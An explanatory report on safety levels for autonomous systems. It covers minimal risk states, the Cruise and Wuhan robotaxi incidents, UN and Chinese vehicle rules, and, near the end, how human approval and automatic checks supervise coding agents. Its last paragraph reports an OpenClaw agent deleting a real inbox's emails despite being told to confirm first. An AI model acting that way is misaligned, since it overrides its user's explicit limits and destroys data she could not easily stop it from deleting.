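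Making a monitor more sensitive reduces misses but adds false alarms, a trade-off that *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes for language models. Even a low rate of false alarms can cancel the benefit of catching failures. Suppose a robot fails at 100 of 1,000 attempts, and stopping a failure early does a fifth as much good as an unnecessary restart does harm. Catching all 100 failures then does as much good as 20 unnecessary restarts do harm, so 20 false alarms among the 900 successes, or 2.2%, cancel the whole benefit.

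*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) did this calculation for two robot-control models, using more than 128,000 simulated continuations of the robots' attempts. Even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. In 15 comparisons, none of the real monitors did better than never intervening, although they were mostly acceptable by the usual measures of detection. But the failures in these simulations only wasted time. A far higher rate of false alarms would be justified where a failure could injure somebody.

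Bloomfield and Rushby would use learned monitors as a middle layer, as in nuclear plants, where a limitation system keeps the reactor within safe limits so that the emergency shutdown is rarely needed. Suppose a self-driving car's main system detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple emergency guard would register an unidentified obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A learned monitor with less confidence in that classification could have the car change lanes much earlier. If the monitor misses the object, the car still has its emergency brake, so the safety case needs only the claim that the monitor makes hard braking rare.

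## What is a minimal risk state, and is it safe?

A minimal risk state is the least dangerous condition that a system can reach when it cannot or should not continue its task. Switching a system off makes it safe only if the danger comes from what the system is doing. An aircraft without working controls will crash, and other vehicles may hit a car that makes an emergency stop in the middle lane of a motorway. Such systems have to get somewhere safer before anyone can safely switch them off.

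In the University of York post, McDermid uses a car and a ship as examples of how minimal risk states differ. The states can differ even more for aircraft and satellites.

| Vehicle | Minimal risk state | What has to keep working | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Parked off the road | Steering, brakes, sensors | Tens of seconds |
| Ship | In port, or holding its position | Engines, steering, lookout | Up to several days |
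| Aircraft | Stopped on a runway | Flight controls, navigation, brakes | Minutes to hours |
| Satellite | "Safe mode" in orbit | Power, control of its orientation, radio | Until engineers on the ground solve the problem |

A parked car stays safe with everything switched off. A satellite can't stop, so it has to keep operating even in its minimal risk state. After a serious fault, it typically turns its solar panels towards the sun, shuts down its instruments and waits for commands, possibly for weeks. If it loses control of its orientation, its batteries can run flat. A ship needs an anchor or engines to hold its position against wind and current. An aircraft has no stable state in the air, so it has to land, which is one of the hardest parts of a flight.

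### An aircraft that landed itself

Garmin's Autoland system can land a small aircraft without a pilot's help. It chooses an airport, tells air traffic control about the emergency, and flies the aircraft there to land. McMillin describes its first use in a real emergency in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine King Air suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The aircraft was at 23,000 feet, where people without extra oxygen soon stop thinking clearly. Autoland switched itself on and landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

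Early reports exaggerated what this proved. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* later carried an update saying that the crew had made a conscious decision. FLYING's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* reported that both pilots were conscious and, after initial confusion, chose to monitor the system instead of disengaging it, because the flying conditions were complex. They could presumably have taken over if it had gone wrong, which an unconscious pilot could not do. One success also rules out only failure probabilities above 95%, by the calculation that engineers use for off switches. Most of the evidence that Autoland is reliable therefore has to come from its design and testing.

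### The minimal risk condition in driving

For road vehicles, the usual term is "minimal risk condition". SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the levels of driving automation, defines it as "a stable, stopped condition". If the vehicle can't or shouldn't finish its trip, a person or the driving system may bring it to this condition to make a crash less likely. The response that gets it there is called the fallback.

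Despite the name, the definition requires only that the risk be lower. BSI, the British standards body, made a similar change to its own definition (*Minimal risk condition*, 2020). In January 2020 it described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June it described a stop made to reduce the risk. Koopman therefore warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

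SAE uses the minimal risk condition to separate level 3 from level 4. A level 3 system does all the driving within its operating domain, but a person must be ready to take over. If the system cannot continue, it alerts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. For example, a system designed for motorway traffic jams may come to a crash scene it can't handle, and the person then steers around it. A level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help. A driverless taxi with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, park on the shoulder and call for assistance.

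Some level 3 systems can also park the car if there is a clear shoulder. They are still level 3, because they can't guarantee that they will reach a minimal risk condition throughout their operating domain. If the person never responds, the car may have a last resort that brings it to a controlled stop in its path. SAE calls this a "failure mitigation strategy" and does not count it as part of the fallback. But SAE does allow a level 4 system to reach a minimal risk condition by stopping in its path. A level 3 car and a level 4 car can therefore both be stopped in the same lane of traffic, with only the level 4 car officially in a minimal risk condition.

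### Bryant Walker Smith's objection

Smith, the legal scholar who wrote about Waymo's traffic jams, argues in a post for Stanford CIS that this makes the definition of level 4 circular:

1. J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure, the system's operating domain and the circumstances.
2. In practice, the condition is then whatever state the system can manage at the time.
3. Any system that reliably stops the car, anywhere, therefore always reaches it.
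4. Reaching it without human help is what defines level 4, so every such system is level 4 and level 3 ceases to exist.

Yet the standard example of level 3 has long been a system that stops the car if the driver doesn't respond, but doesn't consistently get it to the shoulder.

Smith proposes replacing the single condition with two. The *attainable* condition is the state the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. If the driving system can't reach the expected condition, it has failed, even if it reached the best state it could. His three examples all involve level 4 systems.

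| Event | Expected condition | Attainable condition | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane | No |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stopped in the lane | Stopped in the lane | No |
| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | Stopped on the shoulder | Stopped in the lane | Yes |

With a broken driveshaft, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder, and in the blizzard no vehicle could get there safely. After the deer strike, the car could still drive to the shoulder, but the driving system can't detect whether the way is clear. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane. Smith replies that engineers can't redesign humans but can design a driving system to cope with the loss of some hardware. He adds that such a failure doesn't necessarily mean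 the design was bad, since safety engineers assume that things will sometimes fail.

At a minimum, the expected condition requires the car to stop outside any lane in use unless the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. A company can't lower this standard by building a worse driving system. For example, if it leaves out an adequate backup power supply and a power failure keeps the car from reaching the shoulder, the car has still failed to meet the standard.

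SAE could reply that its levels were never meant to measure performance. Its description of J3016's scope says that the levels depend on the role each party is expected to play, whether or not it plays it. A car is then level 3 if its design relies on a person for the fallback, even if it can also stop by itself. This answers the objection about level 3, but a company could still sell a car that stopped in a lane of traffic at every difficulty, and it would meet the definition of level 4. J3016 also contains evidence for Smith's reading, because its example of a level 3 system that reaches the minimal risk condition only where there is a clear shoulder makes sense only if stopping in the lane doesn't count.

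Smith's proposal requires a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, which he acknowledges is a weakness. It isn't obvious which side a brake actuator belongs on, particularly in a car designed from the start to drive itself. However, J3016 already draws such a line when it calls failure mitigation a function of the vehicle rather than the driving system.

### The "mitigated risk condition"

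In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185, on the approval of automated driving systems. The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is weaker than "minimal" because it means only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been, which is closer to what SAE's definition already meant. When the change was only a possibility, Smith called it unfortunate, presumably because a weaker term makes it harder to insist on a minimum standard.

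The rules specify when a vehicle has to reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises wording proposed for the accompanying guidance. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The proposal gives these examples of how it might end up there:

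- stopping in its lane;
- stopping on the shoulder;
- leaving the motorway;
- driving to the nearest parking space.

Stopping places differ greatly in risk. Smith had earlier suggested ranking them, from stopping on the spot to stopping outside a hospital's emergency department. The proposed guidance offers a similar range, but expects the process to vary with the situation and the system's capabilities. Smith's objection applies to the guidance too, because a less capable system may stop in a worse place and still reach a minimal risk state.

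SAE pointed out a related gap while the rules were still in draft. According to SAE International's *ADS* (2026), the draft required manufacturers to report a vehicle's failure to reach the condition. It did not require a report under that heading if the vehicle reached the condition in an unsafe place, which the draft did not define, or came into conflict with others on the way. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) also proposed clarifying that a vehicle leaving its operating domain must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not its system relies on a person for the fallback. This is close to Smith's minimum standard, although a requirement to aim for a safe location is weaker than a requirement to reach one.

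### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over.

The details come from an investigation that Cruise (2024) commissioned from a law firm and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, and filed with California's regulators. Koopman combined the law firm's and Exponent's timelines.

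| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Impact at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Exponent traced the second movement to two mistakes. First, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact because, just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for collision detection detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay put after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to move to the outermost lane after a side collision. Second, the map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so although the car was already in it, the software did not classify the car's position as a suitable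 place to stop.

The car travelled about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. Koopman notes that it might have continued for up to 100 feet. It stopped sooner because she was obstructing one of its wheels, which put the car into what Cruise called a "degraded state". Cruise ranked these states from one to five by how well the car could still drive. In the third it could pull over, and in the fifth it could only stop quickly in its lane. So one safety response cut short the harm another was causing, although the software never recognised that somebody was trapped.

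Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the crash. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman and Exponent agree that the Cruise car should not have moved again, but they differ on whether it could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent thought the collision might have been unavoidable, while Koopman points to a calculation in Exponent's report that braking immediately when the pedestrian entered the lane would have prevented it.

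Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it is blocking traffic. In this case, waiting a few seconds would have let remote staff, who could see and hear what had happened, keep the car where it was. He suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the lane quickly. Waiting is also risky, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car or the staff may be slow to answer, as Waymo's were during the power cut. But collisions are much rarer than dark traffic lights, so a rule limited to collisions would seldom create a long queue for remote help.

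Smith's minimum standard would not have required the car to pull over, because a person under a car is a clear example of surroundings that prevent it from moving. But the car has to detect her. A collision can damage the sensors or put the victim out of their range, so the software may have to choose a safe manoeuvre when its information is least reliable.

These findings come from investigations that Cruise paid for, and parts of Exponent's report are blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume the findings present the company as favourably as possible. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because regulators said the company had not told them about the dragging.

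### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. The police said that several had stopped in the middle of the road because of a suspected system failure, and that nobody had reported an injury (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). They were still investigating the cause. Media reports said that at least 100 cars had stopped, while a later Chinese account gives 80 to 100. Online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of them.

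One car played a recorded message blaming a "network issue", and the company's customer service confirmed the next day that Apollo Go had stopped taking passengers throughout Wuhan. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

People outside the company have suggested that the cars stopped because their designers had programmed them to. FintecDaily repeats an unnamed industry insider's view that something unexpected had probably triggered a safety self-check. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's publication that a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a driving software failure. By July, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) was stating as fact, without naming a source, that lost contact with the cloud had triggered a "minimal risk strategy". This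 would explain the recorded message and why so many cars stopped at once, but it is unconfirmed.

If it is correct, each car may have reached a minimal risk condition in SAE's sense, since it was stopped and stable. But the passengers were not necessarily safe. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, told Wang that his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic close by. His journey, which usually takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. Lu also said that the car pulled off the main carriageway once its emergency call system responded. This suggests that the car could still drive and had a better place to stop, in which case it had not reached the condition Smith would expect.

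### When a hundred cars stop at once

One car stopped in a lane is a manageable hazard if other traffic can get around it and help arrives soon. When many cars stop together, they may block traffic and help may be slow to arrive. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components or machines fail at once for the same reason.

A company could easily overlook the problem. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis running day and night, and each stops in a lane of traffic once every 10,000 hours on average. That makes 876 stops a year, or two or three a day, which five recovery crews can easily handle if each crew needs half an hour per car. Now suppose that once a year a network failure stops another 100 cars at the same moment. The yearly total rises by only 11%, but the crews need ten hours to clear all 100 cars, even if traffic jams don't delay them. A company that measured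 only how often each car stopped would see its good record worsen only slightly.

Within a few weeks of the breakdown in Wuhan, the Chinese authorities had suspended new permits for autonomous driving nationwide, as Gioino reports in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (2026). They had lifted the suspension by late July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). In August, Apollo Go's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outlying districts, where traffic is lighter.

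A draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June, would require a driving system to handle such situations with its on-board resources if communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Cars that can pull over without a network connection would be much less vulnerable to the kind of failure suspected in Wuhan. But they could still stop together for other reasons, such as a faulty software update or a mistake in a shared map. They would also need enough places to stop. On an elevated road with one small lay-by, the first car might fill it, and the next would have to stop in the lane.

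## How can a system be shown to reach a minimal risk state?

As McDermid argued in the University of York post, this level is the hardest to assure because the system has to keep working safely after something, perhaps its AI, has already failed. AI failures are particularly difficult to handle because they may go undetected. A computer can usually detect a dead battery, but a perception system that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post may not detect its mistake, and then the fallback never starts. Even if the fallback does start, the car needs perception to find its way off the road, so a car with only one perception system may have to rely on the component that has just failed.

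In their SACE guidance, Hawkins and colleagues address failures inside the system in stage six and departures from the operating domain in stage seven. A car may have to pull over because of a broken sensor or a blizzard, so its safety case needs to cover both.

### What happens outside the operating domain?

A system can leave its operating domain without making a mistake. For example, a flash flood may cover the road, or an accident may divert a car designed for motorways onto a minor road. The system may also fail to detect the boundary, or detect it when nobody is available to take over. In that last case, Hawkins and colleagues accept that continuing autonomously may be the safest option. Stage 7 has five steps for showing that the system would stay safe.

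Developers first describe how the surroundings outside the domain differ from those inside it, and look for situations that could be dangerous. For example, a drone that loses contact with its base might normally land, but that would be dangerous if a storm had blown it out to sea. Hawkins and colleagues concede that this analysis can't be exhaustive, since it covers only situations that somebody has imagined. Developers also have to consider whether the system can interpret unfamiliar surroundings well enough with its existing sensors.

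**Recognising the boundary.** Suppose a farm robot can work safely in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops, heavy rain turns to sleet and then to snow, with no obvious moment at which the robot leaves its domain. Its developer could make it stop at the first sign of sleet, which would lose some hours of safe work but avoid the need to tell sleet from snow.

Often the system can't measure the relevant condition directly. In another example from the guidance, a car's domain has a maximum rainfall, but its only rain sensor is the one that controls the windscreen wipers. The car therefore treats the wipers' switch to rapid as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers switch at a lower rainfall than the maximum. If the maximum were 10 millimetres an hour and the wipers switched at 7, the car would sometimes respond too early, but if they switched at 12, it could drive in rain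 above the maximum without detecting that it had left its domain. The sensor also has to be reliable enough for this use, and its makers probably designed it for convenience rather than safety.

As with a geofence, developers usually need a margin. A drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20 km/h, might use a simpler limit of 12 km/h. If the wind stays close to 12 km/h, the drone's status could switch rapidly between inside and outside the limit. Developers can prevent this by making the drone count as outside for some minimum time.

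Developers have to check whether the system recognizes when it is approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case, recognition might come too early or too late, be mistaken, or last too long or too briefly. Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers may also need simulation and analysis.

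**Transitions.** The guidance offers a model with four states.

| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | State 1: normal operation | State 2: higher risk, and should be brief |
| Not operating autonomously | State 3 | State 4 |

The system can move from any state to any other, which gives 12 transitions. Moving from state 1 to state 2 increases the risk. Moving from state 1 to state 3 or 4 should be safe if a person takes control in time, but drivers may not do so. Moving from state 3 or 4 to state 2 should never happen, because it means the system has started operating autonomously where nobody has shown it to be safe.

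A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so unless someone can drive it remotely, it can leave state 2 only by returning to its domain or by stopping. The model does not distinguish a vehicle under a person's control from one that has stopped and is waiting for help, so it would help for the taxi's developer to add a separate state for the stopped vehicle.

Developers then choose a minimum risk strategy, which sets out what the system should do outside its domain. An underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise again, but a car caught in bad weather can't change it and needs another way to reduce the risk. The strategy may be a set of behaviours rather than a single action, as in a satellite's safe mode. An underwater robot in a similar mode would also have to avoid endangering other vessels.

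How much risk is acceptable depends partly on who bears it. A car's engineers usually make that judgement, while its passengers and other road users bear the risk. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want developers to document and communicate why they judged the risk acceptable.

The last step is to verify that the system follows its strategy for reaching a minimal risk state. Developers can test the real vehicle, although not in every situation. They can simulate a brake failure in a snowstorm without endangering anyone, but they then have to justify the simulation as a fair model of the road. They can also prove mathematically that a model of the system always follows the strategy, but the proof applies to the real system only if the model is accurate.

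None of this shows that the strategy itself is good, which needs a separate argument. The Cruise car was following its designers' strategy for side collisions when it dragged the pedestrian. The guidance also focuses on a single system before deployment. It considers how that system interacts with others, but a developer would need further analysis to cover a hundred cars stopping at once, as happened in Wuhan.

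### How long does the fallback have to last?

The longer a fallback takes, the more time there is for something else to fail. Suppose that the equipment it depends on fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The chance that it fails during a fallback lasting *T* hours is

1 − exp(−*λT*),

which is close to *λT* when that number is small. The table uses an invented rate of one failure in 10,000 hours.

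| Fallback | Duration | Chance of failure on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Car pulls over | 30 seconds | About 8 in 10 million |
| Ship holds its position until rescuers arrive | 1 day | 0.24% |
| Ship sails to port | 5 days | 1.2% |

The voyage to port lasts 14,400 times as long as the car's manoeuvre. For the ship to be as likely to succeed as the car, its equipment would have to fail only once in 144 million hours, which is in the range of the strictest level of IEC 61508. If the ship instead holds position and is rescued within a day, the risk falls to about a fifth, and holding position may also depend on less equipment than sailing.

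The real rate may be well above the normal one, because the first fault is often a sign of wider trouble:

- Whatever caused it may still be there. Seawater that has shorted one circuit can reach the next.
- The remaining equipment may have to work harder, as when one engine does the work of two.
- Conditions may be worse than usual, particularly if a storm started the trouble.

If these effects made failures ten times as frequent, the ship's chance of failing on the way to port would be 11%.

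The formula also assumes that everything the fallback needs is working when the fallback begins. A backup that has been idle for months may have broken without anyone noticing. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the car's backup brakes have already failed. That is 1,200 times the chance that the equipment fails during the 30 seconds, so the car's developer should concentrate on checking the backup before each trip. For the ship, the same one in 1,000 chance is small compared with the 1.2% chance that equipment fails during the fallback, so the developer would gain more from longer-lasting equipment.

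A constant failure rate reasonably describes parts that break at random. It describes AI components less well, because they tend to fail when they encounter something they can't handle. A car's perception system has more chances to fail while the car crosses three busy lanes in 30 seconds than while it spends 30 seconds slowing down on an empty road.

### What has to be duplicated?

A car that must reach the roadside after any single failure needs redundancy, meaning a second, independent way of doing everything essential to getting there.

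| Function | Possible backup | What could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Second battery with its own wiring | A fire or crash that damages both circuits |
| Braking | Second brake actuator and controller | A shared power supply |
| Sensing | Radar as well as cameras | Snow or mud covering all the sensors |
| Computing | Second computer that can pull the car over | The same mistake in both programs |

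In the stage on failures, Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to examine each part of the design for failures that could be dangerous. Developers can then change the design, add safety requirements or restrict how the system operates. For an office robot whose detector may miss translucent walls, Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding a different type of sensor. A second sensor of the same type would probably miss the same walls.

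The last column of the table lists common-cause failures, which can make redundancy much less useful than it seems. Suppose the ship has two working engines, either of which could take it to port, and each has a 1.2% chance of failing within the five days. If the failures are independent, both engines fail on about one voyage in 7,000. Now suppose 5% of each engine's failures come from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel. Both engines then fail on about one voyage in 1,400.

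A third engine would make little difference. If the contaminated fuel stops all three engines, the figure improves only from one in 1,400 to one in 1,700, compared with about one in 590,000 if the engines failed independently. The shipbuilder would do better to give the second engine its own fuel tank and fill the two tanks from different supplies.

An AI system's equivalent of a separate fuel tank is a fallback that does not rely on the main software. A second computer running the same neural network protects against a burnt-out chip but not against a gap in the network's training. A simpler program might be able to stop the car within its lane using radar alone. But to pull onto the shoulder, it would have to find the shoulder and check that nobody is standing there, which probably requires machine learning again.

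### What do the UN rules of 2026 require?

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted Regulation No. 185 and a closely related set of rules, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The global regulation falls under a separate agreement, whose members include the United States.

Neither binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If no more than a fifth object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* instead reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. The global regulation takes effect only through national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country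 should start the process of adopting all or part of it, or explain in writing why it can't.

The rules have four main parts:

- **A safety case.** The manufacturer has to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk.
- **An audited safety management system.** The manufacturer needs processes for managing risk throughout the driving system's life, and auditors check them.
- **Testing.** The manufacturer tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and has to show that the test environments are credible.
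- **In-service monitoring and reporting.** After deployment, the manufacturer tracks the vehicles' performance and reports safety problems to the authorities.

In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley called the safety case the "center of gravity" of the draft. It added that authorities could demand demonstrations, audits or further tests to check the manufacturer's claims.

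This documentation should include the manufacturer's account of the fallback. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an amendment to the global regulation, proposed two weeks before the vote, on describing how the driving system responds to failures. The response could include fallback operation, redundancy, "diversity of systems" or the removal of automated functions. An assessor could use such a description to look for common-cause failures. However, requiring a description of redundancy is weaker than requiring a specified amount of it.

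The draft was more specific about collisions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, quotes a requirement that included "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent". If the Cruise car had followed such a rule, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. The alliance objected that the rule seemed to assume help would arrive quickly, which does not happen everywhere in the United States.

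China's mandatory rules, published on 30 July 2026, set a more concrete standard for the fallback and apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a level 3 system must be able to change lanes to reach a minimal risk condition if the driver fails to take over. An assessor can test this ability on a track, whereas deciding whether a system is "free from unreasonable risk" requires judging the whole safety case.

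### Does a manufacturer have to report an unsafe stop?

SAE International found that the draft required no report under this heading if a vehicle reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place. That gap seems to remain. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in July the working group revised the proposed guidance on what counts as a failure and removed the provisions on where the vehicle stops. It postponed further work on cases in which the stopping place may have contributed to a collision.

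The same revision added an example of a failure that manufacturers should report, in which the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way its safety case describes. Whether a stop counts as this type of failure therefore depends on the manufacturer's own plan. If the safety case allows the car to stop in a lane of fast traffic, the manufacturer does not have to report such a stop as this type of failure. Smith's objection that a system can meet the definition of level 4 by doing whatever it is able to do also applies here.

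The draft also required reports of serious events, so the authorities would probably learn of a crash into a badly parked robotaxi if it injured someone. But they might not learn of the many earlier times a car stopped in the same place and other drivers narrowly avoided it. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, recommended that American incident reports state whether the car had begun a fallback, had left its operating domain or was receiving remote help. It also wanted companies to report miles driven, because crash counts mean little without mileage.

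The details are still under discussion. In September the UK submitted a paper listing open questions about the condition, including how to assess its risk and what should happen afterwards. Canada proposed that the driving system should have to select a condition as well as try to reach it. A new working group is due to meet for the first time in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

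### Who judges the safety case?

Because the rules leave so much to the safety case, the judgment of whoever assesses it matters a great deal. Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority decides whether to approve a type of vehicle. The draft included requirements for these authorities' competence. Switzerland asked whether the requirements also covered authorities that accept another country's approval, and the UK's representative replied that they covered only the authority granting it, according to the meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs. A mistake by the granting authority could therefore allow an unsafe type of vehicle onto the roads of several countries.

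In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It suggested that the regulator either evaluate safety cases itself or require independent experts to do so.

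The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubted that this would work. It argued that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess a driving system in the full range of real situations, and that reviewing a company's processes depends heavily on the reviewer's judgement. Its members would have to undergo the review, so they have an interest in the outcome. But its point about capacity is similar to McDermid's warning that regulators need the knowledge and skills to oversee these systems. A lack of capacity is a good reason to train assessors rather than to rely on manufacturers alone, who know their systems best but also profit from approving them.

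Assessors need clear instructions too. Another UK paper, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 September 2026, found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement. As a result, two competent authorities could check the same car differently. The UN forum has set up workshops where authorities and manufacturers can share experience to make practice more uniform. The first took place in October.

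"End-to-end" driving systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions, will be harder to judge. Japan has asked the working group to consider them, and its paper lists limited insight into how such a model decides, trouble reproducing its behaviour and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. An assessor checking whether the car could still pull over after its perception failed would have no separate perception component to examine. The assessor could instead require a backup that brings the car to safety without using the model, and focus on whether it works.

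## How do the levels apply to AI agents?

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human input between them. After a single request, a coding agent may read files, write a program, run it and publish the result. People can control an agent in the same four ways they control a car or a ship, but the dangers are more often deleted data and misdirected payments than collisions.

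| Level | Agent that writes code | Agent that moves money | Agent that manages accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Developer approves each command | Clerk approves each payment | Administrator approves each change |
| Override | Developer interrupts the run | Clerk cancels a payment before it goes out | Administrator freezes the agent's own account |
| Automated off switch | A check blocks commands that delete data | The bank refuses payments above a limit | Software halts the agent after ten account closures in an hour |
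| Minimal risk state | Last working version of the program restored | Every payment either complete or cancelled | No customer locked out, and the agent's access withdrawn |

A spending limit is about as simple as the price band on a share. Suppose an agent that pays invoices has a limit of $1,000 per payment and $5,000 per day. If it starts paying a fraudulent supplier $900 at a time, the per-payment limit never applies, but the daily limit stops it after five payments. The company can lose at most $5,000 a day, provided the bank enforces the limit and the agent can't change it. A coding agent is harder to limit this way, because a command that is harmless in one folder may be disastrous in another.

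### How do people supervise agents in practice?

Most published measurements concern coding agents. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file, which is operational control. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work.

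A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers for a trial. Partway through a coding session, each saw a planted request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

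The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so developers working on their own projects may be more careful. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers refused fewer commands as a session went on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default.

By the same figures, these testers would have added little to the check. If each command had needed approval from both, 110 of the 1,053 would still have gone through, compared with 116 under the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for the testers to catch too.

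Many users had already given up operational control. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. In August 2026, Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default. In this mode, the automatic check replaces most of the user's approvals. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

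Users who stop approving each action can still interrupt the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but possibly few of the interruptions were about danger. The most common reason was to give the agent missing information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

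People correct agents much more often after the work than during it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to its output after 46% of them. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far less often than Anthropic had found. Objecting afterwards works well for code, because developers can restore an earlier version, but it is too late if the agent has already emailed a customer.

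Reviewing a coding agent's code carefully does not seem to make developers careful about which of its actions they approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. These types included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Knowing the risks is evidently not enough to keep people attentive either, since 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who did not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

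Supervision may work better earlier in the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan its work. This fits the high rejection rate for plans. A plan is short and arrives while the user is thinking about the task, whereas the fiftieth permission request interrupts the user's other work.

### Two agents that did damage

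In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting emails from the real inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, had managed a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

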